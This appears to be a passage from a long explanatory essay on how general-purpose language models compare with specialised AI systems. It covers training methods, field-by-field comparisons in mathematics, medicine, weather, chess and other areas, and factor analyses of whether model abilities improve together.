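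The results were also very uneven. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and got 80% of three-digit sums right, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. When it had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. Skills did not always appear as smoothly as the loss fell. A version with 13 billion parameters got only half of two-digit sums right, and less than a tenth of the problems in nearly every harder kind of arithmetic. The scaling laws would have predicted the full model's loss quite well, but they did not predict that it would be able to add.

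Brown and colleagues could not settle whether GPT-3 learnt new tasks from its prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training, and thought that the answer varied by task. It must have learnt to translate in pre-training, since 64 sentence pairs are too few to learn French from. Removing stray symbols looks more like new learning, because the task is artificial and the model could hardly do it without examples. The arithmetic was not simple recall either. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was calculating.

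The answer makes little difference to the claim about separate construction, because either way the developer doesn't have to build a separate system for each task. It matters more to the claim that skill at one task carries over little to others. If the model only recognises tasks, it may be a large collection of narrow skills that share one set of parameters, and it would fail at a task unlike anything in its training text.

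### Instructions, reasoning and tools

Brown and his colleagues expected prediction alone to reach a limit. The training loss counts every word equally, however trivial, and they thought useful assistants might need to take "goal-directed actions" as well as predict. They suggested learning from human judgements, using reinforcement learning, and adding images, all of which developers later did.

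A model that has only been pre-trained continues text rather than following instructions. Given a question, it may produce five more, because exam papers list questions one after another. Instruction tuning corrects this by fine-tuning the model on requests paired with good responses. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned a model on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions. They tested it on types of task they had held back, and found that training on some instructions helped it follow others. It beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples.

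To train GPT-3 on human preferences, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push GPT-3 towards answers that scored well. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. After this training, users no longer had to phrase a prompt so that the answer was its most likely continuation. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with the same approach, to the public in November 2022.

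Problems with several steps remained difficult because the models tended to answer immediately. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a partial remedy called chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show the working as well as the answer. Just adding "Let's think step by step" also helped. Developers then began to train models to reason this way, using reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and the training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that succeeded.

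OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known product of this method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published more detail in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded an experimental model, R1-Zero, only for correct final answers and the right layout, and gave it no worked solutions written by people. The model's first-try success rate on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Such models also use a lot of computing power while they answer. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) cites OpenAI's finding that using more computing power at this stage predictably improves the answers.

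This training removed the need for human demonstrations of each skill, at least where a program can check for success. It also brought back some task-specific work, because someone has to collect the problems and write the checks, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for legal advice.

Another reason to build separate systems was that some jobs need special machinery, and tool use addressed this. GPT-3 was bad at adding long numbers, which any pocket calculator does perfectly. In *Toolformer* (2023), Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta trained a language model to write requests to a calculator, a search engine and other programs in the middle of its text. They had the model propose places for these requests and used next-word prediction to choose among them, keeping those where the program's reply lowered the loss on the words that followed. Later systems use a language model as the core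 of an agent, which repeats this cycle of request and reply many times and reads each result before choosing the next action. A developer can now give the same model a new job by connecting it to different software, without retraining it.

### Could this have been foreseen?

In 2016 there was little evidence that work on language would produce general-purpose models. Andrew Ng had hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data but could not say when it would come. Pre-training on text turned out to be that breakthrough. Radford and his colleagues say one hint came from a 2018 project, in which a model trained to write Wikipedia articles also learnt to translate names between languages.

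The forecast was public from early 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI acknowledged that the model performed worse than specialised systems, but reasoned that tasks such as translation are part of predicting text in general, so more data and computing power should improve its performance on them. It added that others had published similar hypotheses. OpenAI had a stake in the idea, but it had also published the measurements behind it.

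Other specialists disagreed after looking at similar evidence. One test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage, which can be predicted only from the passage as a whole. Doubling the size of the largest models had raised the record by only 1.5%, and these critics concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues disputed this with results from GPT-3, which raised the record from 68.0% to 76.2% without examples and to 86.4% with them. Some test passages were in GPT-3's training data, but leaving them out changed the score by less than half a point.

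The second AI100 panel reported in 2021, a year after GPT-3 was released. AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* describes a "major leap" in language processing and notes that the new models could write news stories, poems and computer code that were often hard to tell from human work. It also says the models had no "deep understanding" of what they processed, which limited their use in sensitive applications. Their superhuman scores on some question-answering tests came partly from accidental patterns in the questions. AI100's *SQ9. What are the most promising opportunities for AI?* mentions GPT-3 briefly, as "nascent progress" in text that was realistic but not yet reliable or accurate, and predicts that it will make summaries and chat programs sound more natural.

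These criticisms were fair descriptions of GPT-3. But the panel placed language models under "Language Processing", alongside headings such as vision, games, robotics and finance, so a reader would have taken them for progress in one more specialised field. Meanwhile, self-driving cars, a leading example of targeted progress in 2016, had disappointed. The 2021 panel wrote that the optimistic predictions of five years earlier had "failed to materialize".

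Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, came closer to seeing the change but still classed AI systems as narrow. In *From So Simple a Beginning*, Shadbolt (2022) compared them to species, each adapted to its own niche, and wrote that they remained "singular task-achieving architectures, often termed narrow AI". His main evidence was that a system built for one task was hard to adapt to another. IBM's Watson had beaten the best human players at *Jeopardy!*, but attempts to turn it into a physician produced only assistants for routine tasks. Yet the same essay describes GPT-3 as adaptable to a wide range of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that each system has its own niche.

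Shadbolt's conclusion makes more sense as a claim about AGI. He associated general intelligence with language, memory, problem-solving and, for some people, a body and self-awareness, and GPT-3 lacked several of these. Like the White House report, he divided AI into narrow and general, and he classed GPT-3 as narrow. In September 2024, the economist Korinek wrote that all AI systems had been narrow "just a few years ago" and that language models were increasingly general-purpose.

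### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson" in March 2019, a month after GPT-2. He argued that the same pattern had recurred throughout seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps for a while but then holds it back, and a more general method that uses growing computing power eventually overtakes it. The lesson is bitter because the knowledge researchers are proudest of turns out to matter least. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

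GPT-3 fits this account well, since it translated without any built-in grammar or dictionary. But Sutton did not quite predict GPT-3 in his 2019 essay, because a general method can still produce narrow systems. With AlphaZero, DeepMind used the same design and learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. Somebody could have accepted everything in Sutton's essay and still expected specialised models, all made in the same way.

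Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had dismissed malevolent AI in 2014, replied within days in a post called "A Better Lesson". He objected that human ingenuity was still needed but had moved elsewhere. Image-recognition networks work well partly because people designed them to treat an object the same wherever it appears in the picture, and people also chose and labelled the training data. He added that computing power could not keep getting cheaper as it had, and that its energy use was a problem in itself.

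The history of language models partly supports this. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had voted for, GPT-3's builders filtered their web text and gave extra weight to sources they trusted, and instruction tuning relied on paid contractors. People also designed the Transformer, although Kaplan's group found that its exact proportions made little difference. Brooks was right that human labour was still needed, but most of it now went into a single model and improved many tasks at once. The forecasts of 2016 had assumed that developers would have to repeat that labour for every application.

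## Where do specialised systems still outperform general ones?

A general-purpose model can replace a specialised system only if it does the job about as well. By 2026, general models had outperformed specialised ones in some fields that depend on written reasoning, but in others, such as weather forecasting, they barely compete with specialised systems.

### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted the problems with two specialised systems. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. It was trained by reinforcement learning, using Lean's checker to identify which attempts had succeeded. AlphaGeometry 2 works only on geometry.

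At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 would have earned a student a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days to solve the others.

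A year later, Gemini Deep Think, a version of DeepMind's general model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 35 points, enough for gold. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it solved five of the six problems perfectly. According to IT-Online, it worked from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. The Decoder reports that it used no external tools.

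The two scores come from different sets of problems and differ by the value of a single problem. The change in conditions is better evidence of progress, since Deep Think needed neither a translator nor extra days. But DeepMind had prepared it for the contest with a curated collection of good solutions and some hints on approaching IMO problems, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. AlphaProof also still has one advantage, since a computer can verify its proofs, while human graders had to read Deep Think's.

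### Finance and medicine

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on roughly equal parts financial documents and general text. Within months, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, which had no special training in finance. On a set of multi-step questions about company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%.

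Studies in medicine gave conflicting results in 2023. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* found that models with only 345 million parameters, pre-trained on clinical notes and fine-tuned for a task, did substantially better than much larger general models that were only prompted. Then Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4. It picks solved questions similar to the new one as examples, has the model write out its reasoning, and chooses the most common answer from several attempts with the answer choices shuffled. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reports that this matched or beat specialised medical fine-tuning on standard tests. On questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt, while Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. Much of the conflict probably arises because hospital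 notes are private and full of local shorthand, while exam questions resemble the textbooks and websites that general models train on.

Later comparisons of medical language models also seem to conflict. *BRIDGE* (2025), which tested 95 models on real clinical text, found that the specialised models did not outperform the general ones. The most versatile specialised model, Google's MedGemma-27B, came 14th. *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, and found that medical training improved results on most of its datasets.

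These findings are compatible, because medical training improves a given model, but a newer or larger general model may still be better. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* notes that the poor results of most medical models did not prove that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, since the models also differed in generation, scale and overall ability. The same caution applies to BloombergGPT.

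### The dispute over OpenEvidence

In June 2026, two studies of finished products available to doctors reached opposite conclusions. Both included OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature that the company estimates 40% of American physicians use. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the first study, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another clinical product, with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

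Oermann's group began with 500 questions from two public collections, MedQA and HealthBench, and had three AI models grade the answers. Peer reviewers objected that general models might have been trained on the reference answers, so the researchers added 100 real questions from physicians. Three doctors from a panel of twelve graded each response to these without knowing which system had produced it. The general models did better on all three sets.

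In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, again without being told which systems had written them. The 620 questions were ones that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. On accuracy, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two equal in the rest. OpenEvidence also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Averaged over the three rivals, its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points on accuracy and 39 on the quality of its sources.

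Answer length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor results. Its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its pairs, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. But OpenEvidence's answers were similar in length to Claude's and Gemini's, so length doesn't explain its lead over them.

Each kind of system did better on questions from its own users. Oermann's real questions came from a version of ChatGPT for organisations, and Feng's came from OpenEvidence. Doctors may take different kinds of problem to each system. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre and took no part in Oermann's study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

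Both studies also used HealthBench questions and still disagreed, so the source of the questions can't fully explain the difference. On those questions, OpenEvidence led by 14 points on accuracy in Feng's study. The two groups used different versions of the general models and different graders. Feng and colleagues tried AI graders as well as doctors, and found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which is a reason to distrust the AI grading in the NYU study. Yet the AI graders in Feng's study mostly agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best.

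Both studies are open to suspicion. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng's study and paid the doctors, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 it emailed completed the evaluation. It accuses Oermann's group of seeking access to its system to build a competitor, while Oermann says the group disclosed its interests properly. In any case, the comparison was between general language models and a customised one. Feng and colleagues credit their result to "substantial engineering and customization" and do not claim that general models are unsuited to the work.

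### Tools that read scans

Radiology software is closer to what the forecasters of 2016 expected. A typical product examines one type of scan for one finding, such as bleeding in the brain, and alerts a radiologist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 devices on it, of which 1,230, or 76%, are for radiology. The FDA authorised 18 of the listed devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. The list runs to 29 June 2026, and the FDA does not consider it comprehensive (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026).

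Mesko found no device on the list that uses a large language model or other AI that generates text, images or similar content. So ten years after the forecast, developers in this field are still building application by application. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that 502 of 740 companies had a single authorised device. Pouyan Golshani, the radiologist who led that analysis, attributes radiology's share to the fact that scans were already digital, in common file formats, and on systems that delivered them to the person reading them, but his study did not test this explanation.

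The tools are becoming broader. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company announcement, describes a lung-scan tool that the FDA cleared for ten findings in a single decision. In September, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) included chest X-ray software based on a foundation model, a large pre-trained model that developers adapt to many uses.

The number of authorisations does not measure how well the devices work. All but 61 of the 1,614 reached the market by a route that requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications and found three devices that had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. In December 2026 ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical equipment,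 announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in hospitals.

Better evidence that specialisation helps with medical images comes from MedGemma, which Google made by further training its small general model, Gemma 3, on medical data. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma surpassed much larger general models on medical image tasks and lost only a little of Gemma's general ability. MedGemma's smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, cost a five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. MedGemma does many tasks within medicine, so it is much broader than a system that only detects brain bleeds.

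### Proteins and weather

Specialised systems lead most clearly where the answer is a large set of physical measurements. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. From well over 100,000 laboratory-measured structures, the network learned to turn such clues into coordinates. In the 2020 blind test of prediction methods, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable with experiment.

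General language models have produced nothing similar to AlphaFold's protein structure predictions on their own. In 2024 Alexander Ille and colleagues asked GPT-4 for atomic coordinates, and it produced them for the 20 standard amino acids and a simple helix. Later models would probably do better, but researchers have little reason to test them when they can run AlphaFold.

In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a machine-learning model called AIFS into daily operation. The model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then starts again from that prediction. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. ECMWF trained it on decades of past weather, reconstructed by combining observations with a physical model. ECMWF reported that AIFS beat its physics-based forecasts on many measures, by up to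 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

Google's WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, produces hundreds of possible outcomes from one starting point, each in under a minute on a single chip. Its predecessor, GenCast, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, on 97% of 1,320 measures. These tests compared specialised AI with a physical simulation, not with general AI. A chatbot asked for a weather forecast has to look up one made elsewhere.

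### Chess and driving

In August 2025 the data-science platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, is rated at about 3,600. The standard rating formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

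*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where *D* is the difference in rating. With a difference of 2,400, o3 could expect about one point from a million games. Ratings for engines and people come from separate pools and Carlsen's figure was a guess, so the result is only an indication of scale. General models have also improved since.

Language models play chess worse than specialised systems because of what they are trained on, not because of their Transformer design. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games, using the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations as the correct answers. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people, without searching through future moves. Language models use the same kind of network but play far worse, even though their training text includes a lot about chess.

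A self-driving car's software has to work out where everything is, predict where it will move and choose a path within a fraction of a second, on a computer that fits in the car. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In 2024 Waymo researchers adapted Gemini to plan a car's path directly from camera images. The experimental model, EMMA, did very well on recorded driving data. But it could handle only a few frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power, so the researchers did not present it as ready for the road.

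Waymo has since put part of this approach into its main system. In December 2025 it described a component, trained with the help of Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, while a faster component processes the sensor data. Waymo trains large models, then uses them to train smaller ones that can run in the car.

### Tables and speech

Banks and hospitals usually keep loan and admission records in tables, with a row for each case and a column for each fact. For years the best way to predict a missing column was a method such as XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A company had to train a new model for each table.

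Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN in *Nature* in January 2025. They pre-trained the network on millions of artificial tables so that it can fill in missing values in a new table straight away. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it predicted categories better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of older methods did after four hours of tuning. TabPFN can handle tables about almost any subject, but it only fills in missing values, so it is hard to classify as either specialised or general.

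Language models have an edge when examples are very scarce. Josh Gardner and colleagues (2024) adapted a general model from Meta to tables written out as text. With 32 or fewer labelled rows, it was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and an earlier version of TabPFN. The general model can use what it learned from text about terms such as "blood pressure" and "mortgage", whereas XGBoost treats every column as bare numbers. This advantage shrinks as the number of rows grows, because the table itself supplies more of the information.

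Speech transcription shows a similar trade-off between knowledge and speed. In mid-2025 the most accurate system on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, was Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, with an average word error rate of 5.63%. It combines an audio-processing network with a general language model from Alibaba. Nvidia's Parakeet, a smaller system built only for transcription, had an error rate of 6.05% but ran about eight times as fast. A company with millions of hours of calls to transcribe might reasonably prefer Parakeet.

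Several of the comparisons in the table are between a specialised system and either a general model from a different year or a competing system adapted to the task.

| Task | Specialised system | General model | Date | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think | 2024 and 2025 | General ahead, 35 to 28, on different problems | Google DeepMind |
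| Questions on company reports | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | 2023 | General ahead, 76% to 43% | Li and colleagues |
| Medical exam questions | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 2023 | General ahead, 90.2% to 86.5% | Nori and colleagues |
| Doctors' questions to ChatGPT | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | General ahead | Spichak |
| Doctors' questions to OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | Specialised ahead by 25 points on accuracy | Feng and colleagues |
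| Medical images | MedGemma | Larger general models | Model released 2025 | Specialised ahead for its size | *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2 | GPT-4 | 2020 and 2024 | Specialised far ahead | DeepMind; Ille and colleagues |
| Weather | AIFS, WeatherNext 2 | None tested | 2025 | Specialised AI ahead of physical simulation on many measures | ECMWF; Google |
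| Chess | Stockfish | o3 | 2025 | Specialised far ahead, about 3,600 to 1,200 | Carlsen's estimate for o3 |
| Driving | Waymo's system | EMMA, adapted from Gemini | 2024 | EMMA strong on recorded data, not ready for the road | Waymo |
| Tables with 32 or fewer solved rows | XGBoost, early TabPFN | Meta's model, adapted to tables | 2024 | General ahead by 5 to 15 points | Gardner and colleagues |
| Speech transcription | Parakeet | Canary-Qwen, a hybrid | 2025 | Hybrid slightly more accurate, specialised faster | Open ASR Leaderboard |

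### What predicts the winner

General models tend to outperform specialised ones on work that resembles the text and pictures people put online, such as exam questions, financial reports and mathematical proofs. Protein coordinates and air pressure readings are also plentiful, but they are stored as numbers in scientific archives, and a model learns little about them from articles on biology or the weather. Tables fall in between because their column headings are words and their contents are often numbers.

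Specialised systems also do well where exact measurements or a simulator can supply training examples. AlphaFold learned from protein structures measured in laboratories, and AIFS learned from decades of reconstructed weather. A chess program can generate as many games as its developers have the computing power to run, because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics fits this explanation less well, since a general model overtook AlphaProof even though Lean could check AlphaProof's proofs exactly. But general models can learn from a large body of written mathematics, and their developers can also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. So an exact checker favours a specialised system mainly when written material teaches little about the task.

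Practical limits such as speed and cost can favour a specialised system even where a general model is good enough. A self-driving car has to react faster than a long chain of reasoning allows, and a hospital that analyses every scan may value MedGemma's low running cost more than a few points of accuracy.

Certification also favours narrow tools. The maker of a brain-bleed detector can gather a representative set of scans, count the errors and submit the figures to a regulator. A system that accepts any question has no comparable set of inputs to test. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA's device centre conceded that testing every possible input to a generative device is impractical, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The centre is considering competence tests instead, modelled on how doctors qualify, followed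 by evidence from real or realistic clinical use. If it adopts them, the absence of language models from the FDA's list may prove to have been due as much to the rules as to the technology.

### Hybrids

Many products now avoid the choice by having a general model call a specialised one as a tool. Suppose a farmer asks an assistant whether to spray a field on Thursday. The general model requests a wind and rain forecast for that place and time, in the format a weather service accepts. The specialised model returns the forecast as numbers, which the general model compares with the instructions for the spray before writing a reply. This works without training the general model to forecast weather or the weather model to answer questions about spraying.

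The farmer would see one assistant that seems good at everything. If the general model makes the right request and reads the answer correctly 95% of the time, and the forecast is right 90% of the time, then both steps are right in about 86% of cases, assuming the errors are independent. A test of the assistant would measure only that 86%, and would not show that a better forecast could add more than a better language model, or that without the tool the general model's answers would be guesses.

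General models can also be used inside a product that looks specialised. AlphaProof is a partial example, because DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate practice problems into Lean. A clearer example is Doctorina, a diagnostic product that *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested against doctors and general models on 150 cases. Its "doctor" component used OpenAI's o3, and two versions of GPT-5 handled the final recommendations, translation, attachments and follow-up. A routing program passed the case between them. Doctorina's makers had not built their own medical model, so any difference between Doctorina and plain GPT-5 would come from the instructions, the division of labour and the choice of models.

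A fairer comparison would give the general model the same tools and reference material as the specialised product, and would also test the product without its tools. Feng and colleagues partly did this by letting the general models search the web, but they gave the models little clinical prompting. They say their result compares the systems as a doctor would encounter them through an ordinary interface, and does not show the best the underlying models can do.

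## Do general models improve at everything together, or one skill at a time?

In a hybrid product, the weather model and the language model are separate programs, so a developer can improve one without affecting the other. A general model has a single set of parameters, but it may still be a bundle of separate skills, strong where its developer built training tasks and weak elsewhere. The 2016 expectation could still be right in this sense. The opposite view is that one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps with all of them.

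*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, contrasts a "deep" world, where a model's skills improve together, with a "contingent" world, where developers do unrelated work for each skill and produce broad models only because customers want them. Early language models fit the deep world, because learning to predict the next word improved many skills at once. AlphaGo fits the contingent world, since it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Today's developers combine pre-training on text with heavy training on chosen tasks, so their models could fit either description.

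### Training on checkable tasks

Pre-training covers every subject in the text, but the reinforcement learning that follows is more selective. To make a model better at repairing software, a developer might collect faulty programs, each with automatic tests that a correct repair must pass. The model writes, say, 16 repairs for each program, and each repair earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. One common scheme then subtracts the average reward for that program from each repair's reward. If 4 of the 16 repairs pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training makes the successful repairs more probable and the failed ones less so.

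If all 16 repairs fail, or all 16 pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the model sometimes solves. Where no program can check the result, as with a tactful letter of condolence, the model's skill changes only through transfer or some other kind of training. A developer who built only programming problems, even thousands of them, could end up with a model that programs very well but has improved little at other tasks.

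Whether training on one skill improves others depends on what the successful attempts have in common. Checking an intermediate result, or giving up on an approach that isn't working, helps in almost any subject, while knowing the quirks of one programming library helps only with programs that use it. The reward is the same in both cases, so a rising score on programming problems could come from either kind of learning.

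Epoch AI points out that developers are investing heavily in practice environments for particular industries. This suggests that they do not expect skills learned in other fields to transfer well enough to make such training unnecessary. But Epoch AI acknowledges that specialised training tasks might also improve a model in other fields.

### A common factor in test scores

The main evidence for a shared ability comes from a method psychologists devised to study people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same analysis to language models, treating each model as a person taking a set of tests.

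The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. Researchers rescale every column to have the same average and spread, so that an easy benchmark counts as much as a hard one. They then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Its share of the total variation shows how well a single number per model could summarise the whole table.

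If there are *K* benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If five benchmarks are unrelated (*r* = 0), the first component accounts for 20% of the variation. The share rises to 77% when *r* is 0.71 and to 100% when the correlation is perfect.

Krakauer had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50%, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac. They found 66% across 12 benchmarks and, according to Krakauer, 591 models, but suspected that the similarity of their tests had inflated the figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation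 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The one exception among the early studies is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which identified three factors in the scores of 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Epoch AI analysed a more varied collection, including tests of computer use, video and research mathematics. The first component accounted for about half the variation, whereas the formula gives only a few percent for dozens of unrelated benchmarks. However, most models had no score on most of the tests, and Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may have inflated the first component's share.

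| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the largest factor or component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later | About 50% |

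In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The second figure should be much lower if mathematics and programming were entirely separate skills, although something other than shared ability could make models good at both. This agreement between rankings led Epoch AI to publish a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale.

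### Could size explain the pattern?

Larger models might be better at everything because they have room for more separate skills. Similarly, a large library has more books than a small one on both chess and cookery, even though reading about chess doesn't help anyone cook. A table of the number of books each library has on each subject would therefore have a strong first component, but that component would measure only the size of the library.

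In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tested this on 4,395 openly available models. He used their scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with tasks such as counting objects, spotting sarcasm and keeping track of items as people swap them. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, accounting for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Parameter count predicted 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Kearns concluded that the supposed general ability is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

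Other results in the thesis weaken that conclusion. Kearns estimated how well each model should do on each task given its size, subtracted the estimates from the actual scores, and correlated the remainders. If size explained everything, the remainders should be uncorrelated, but the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

The dominant factor split into three when Kearns both added size to the analysis and replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. But the curve alone produced almost the same three factors, so the split seems to depend much more on the choice of curve than on size.

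Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale, because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. This could explain some of the correlation that remained after Kearns's adjustment. Krakauer instead removed the trend by which later models score higher. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark still tended to be unusually good on the others. General progress over time can't easily explain that result, but it fits the contingent world if the richest developers can afford more training of every kind.

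Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length. On four of the benchmarks, its share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024. But the later group is too small to establish a decline.

Krakauer also argues that specialisation appears once the common factor is removed, because most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. They are negative largely because of the arithmetic. Removing an evenly weighted first component from five benchmarks leaves remainders that add up to about zero for each model, so a model that is above expectation on one must be below it on others. The average correlation would be about −0.25 even without any specialisation. The pairs that stayed positive, competition mathematics with graduate-level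 science and school mathematics with programming, are more informative, but with 19 models they are only a hint.

Epoch AI found a more recognisable sign of specialisation in its second component. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest. The component was only borderline significant when compared with random data, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on programming and computer tasks, and suggests that this work did not improve the models' mathematics equally.

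### Clocks, laboratories and households

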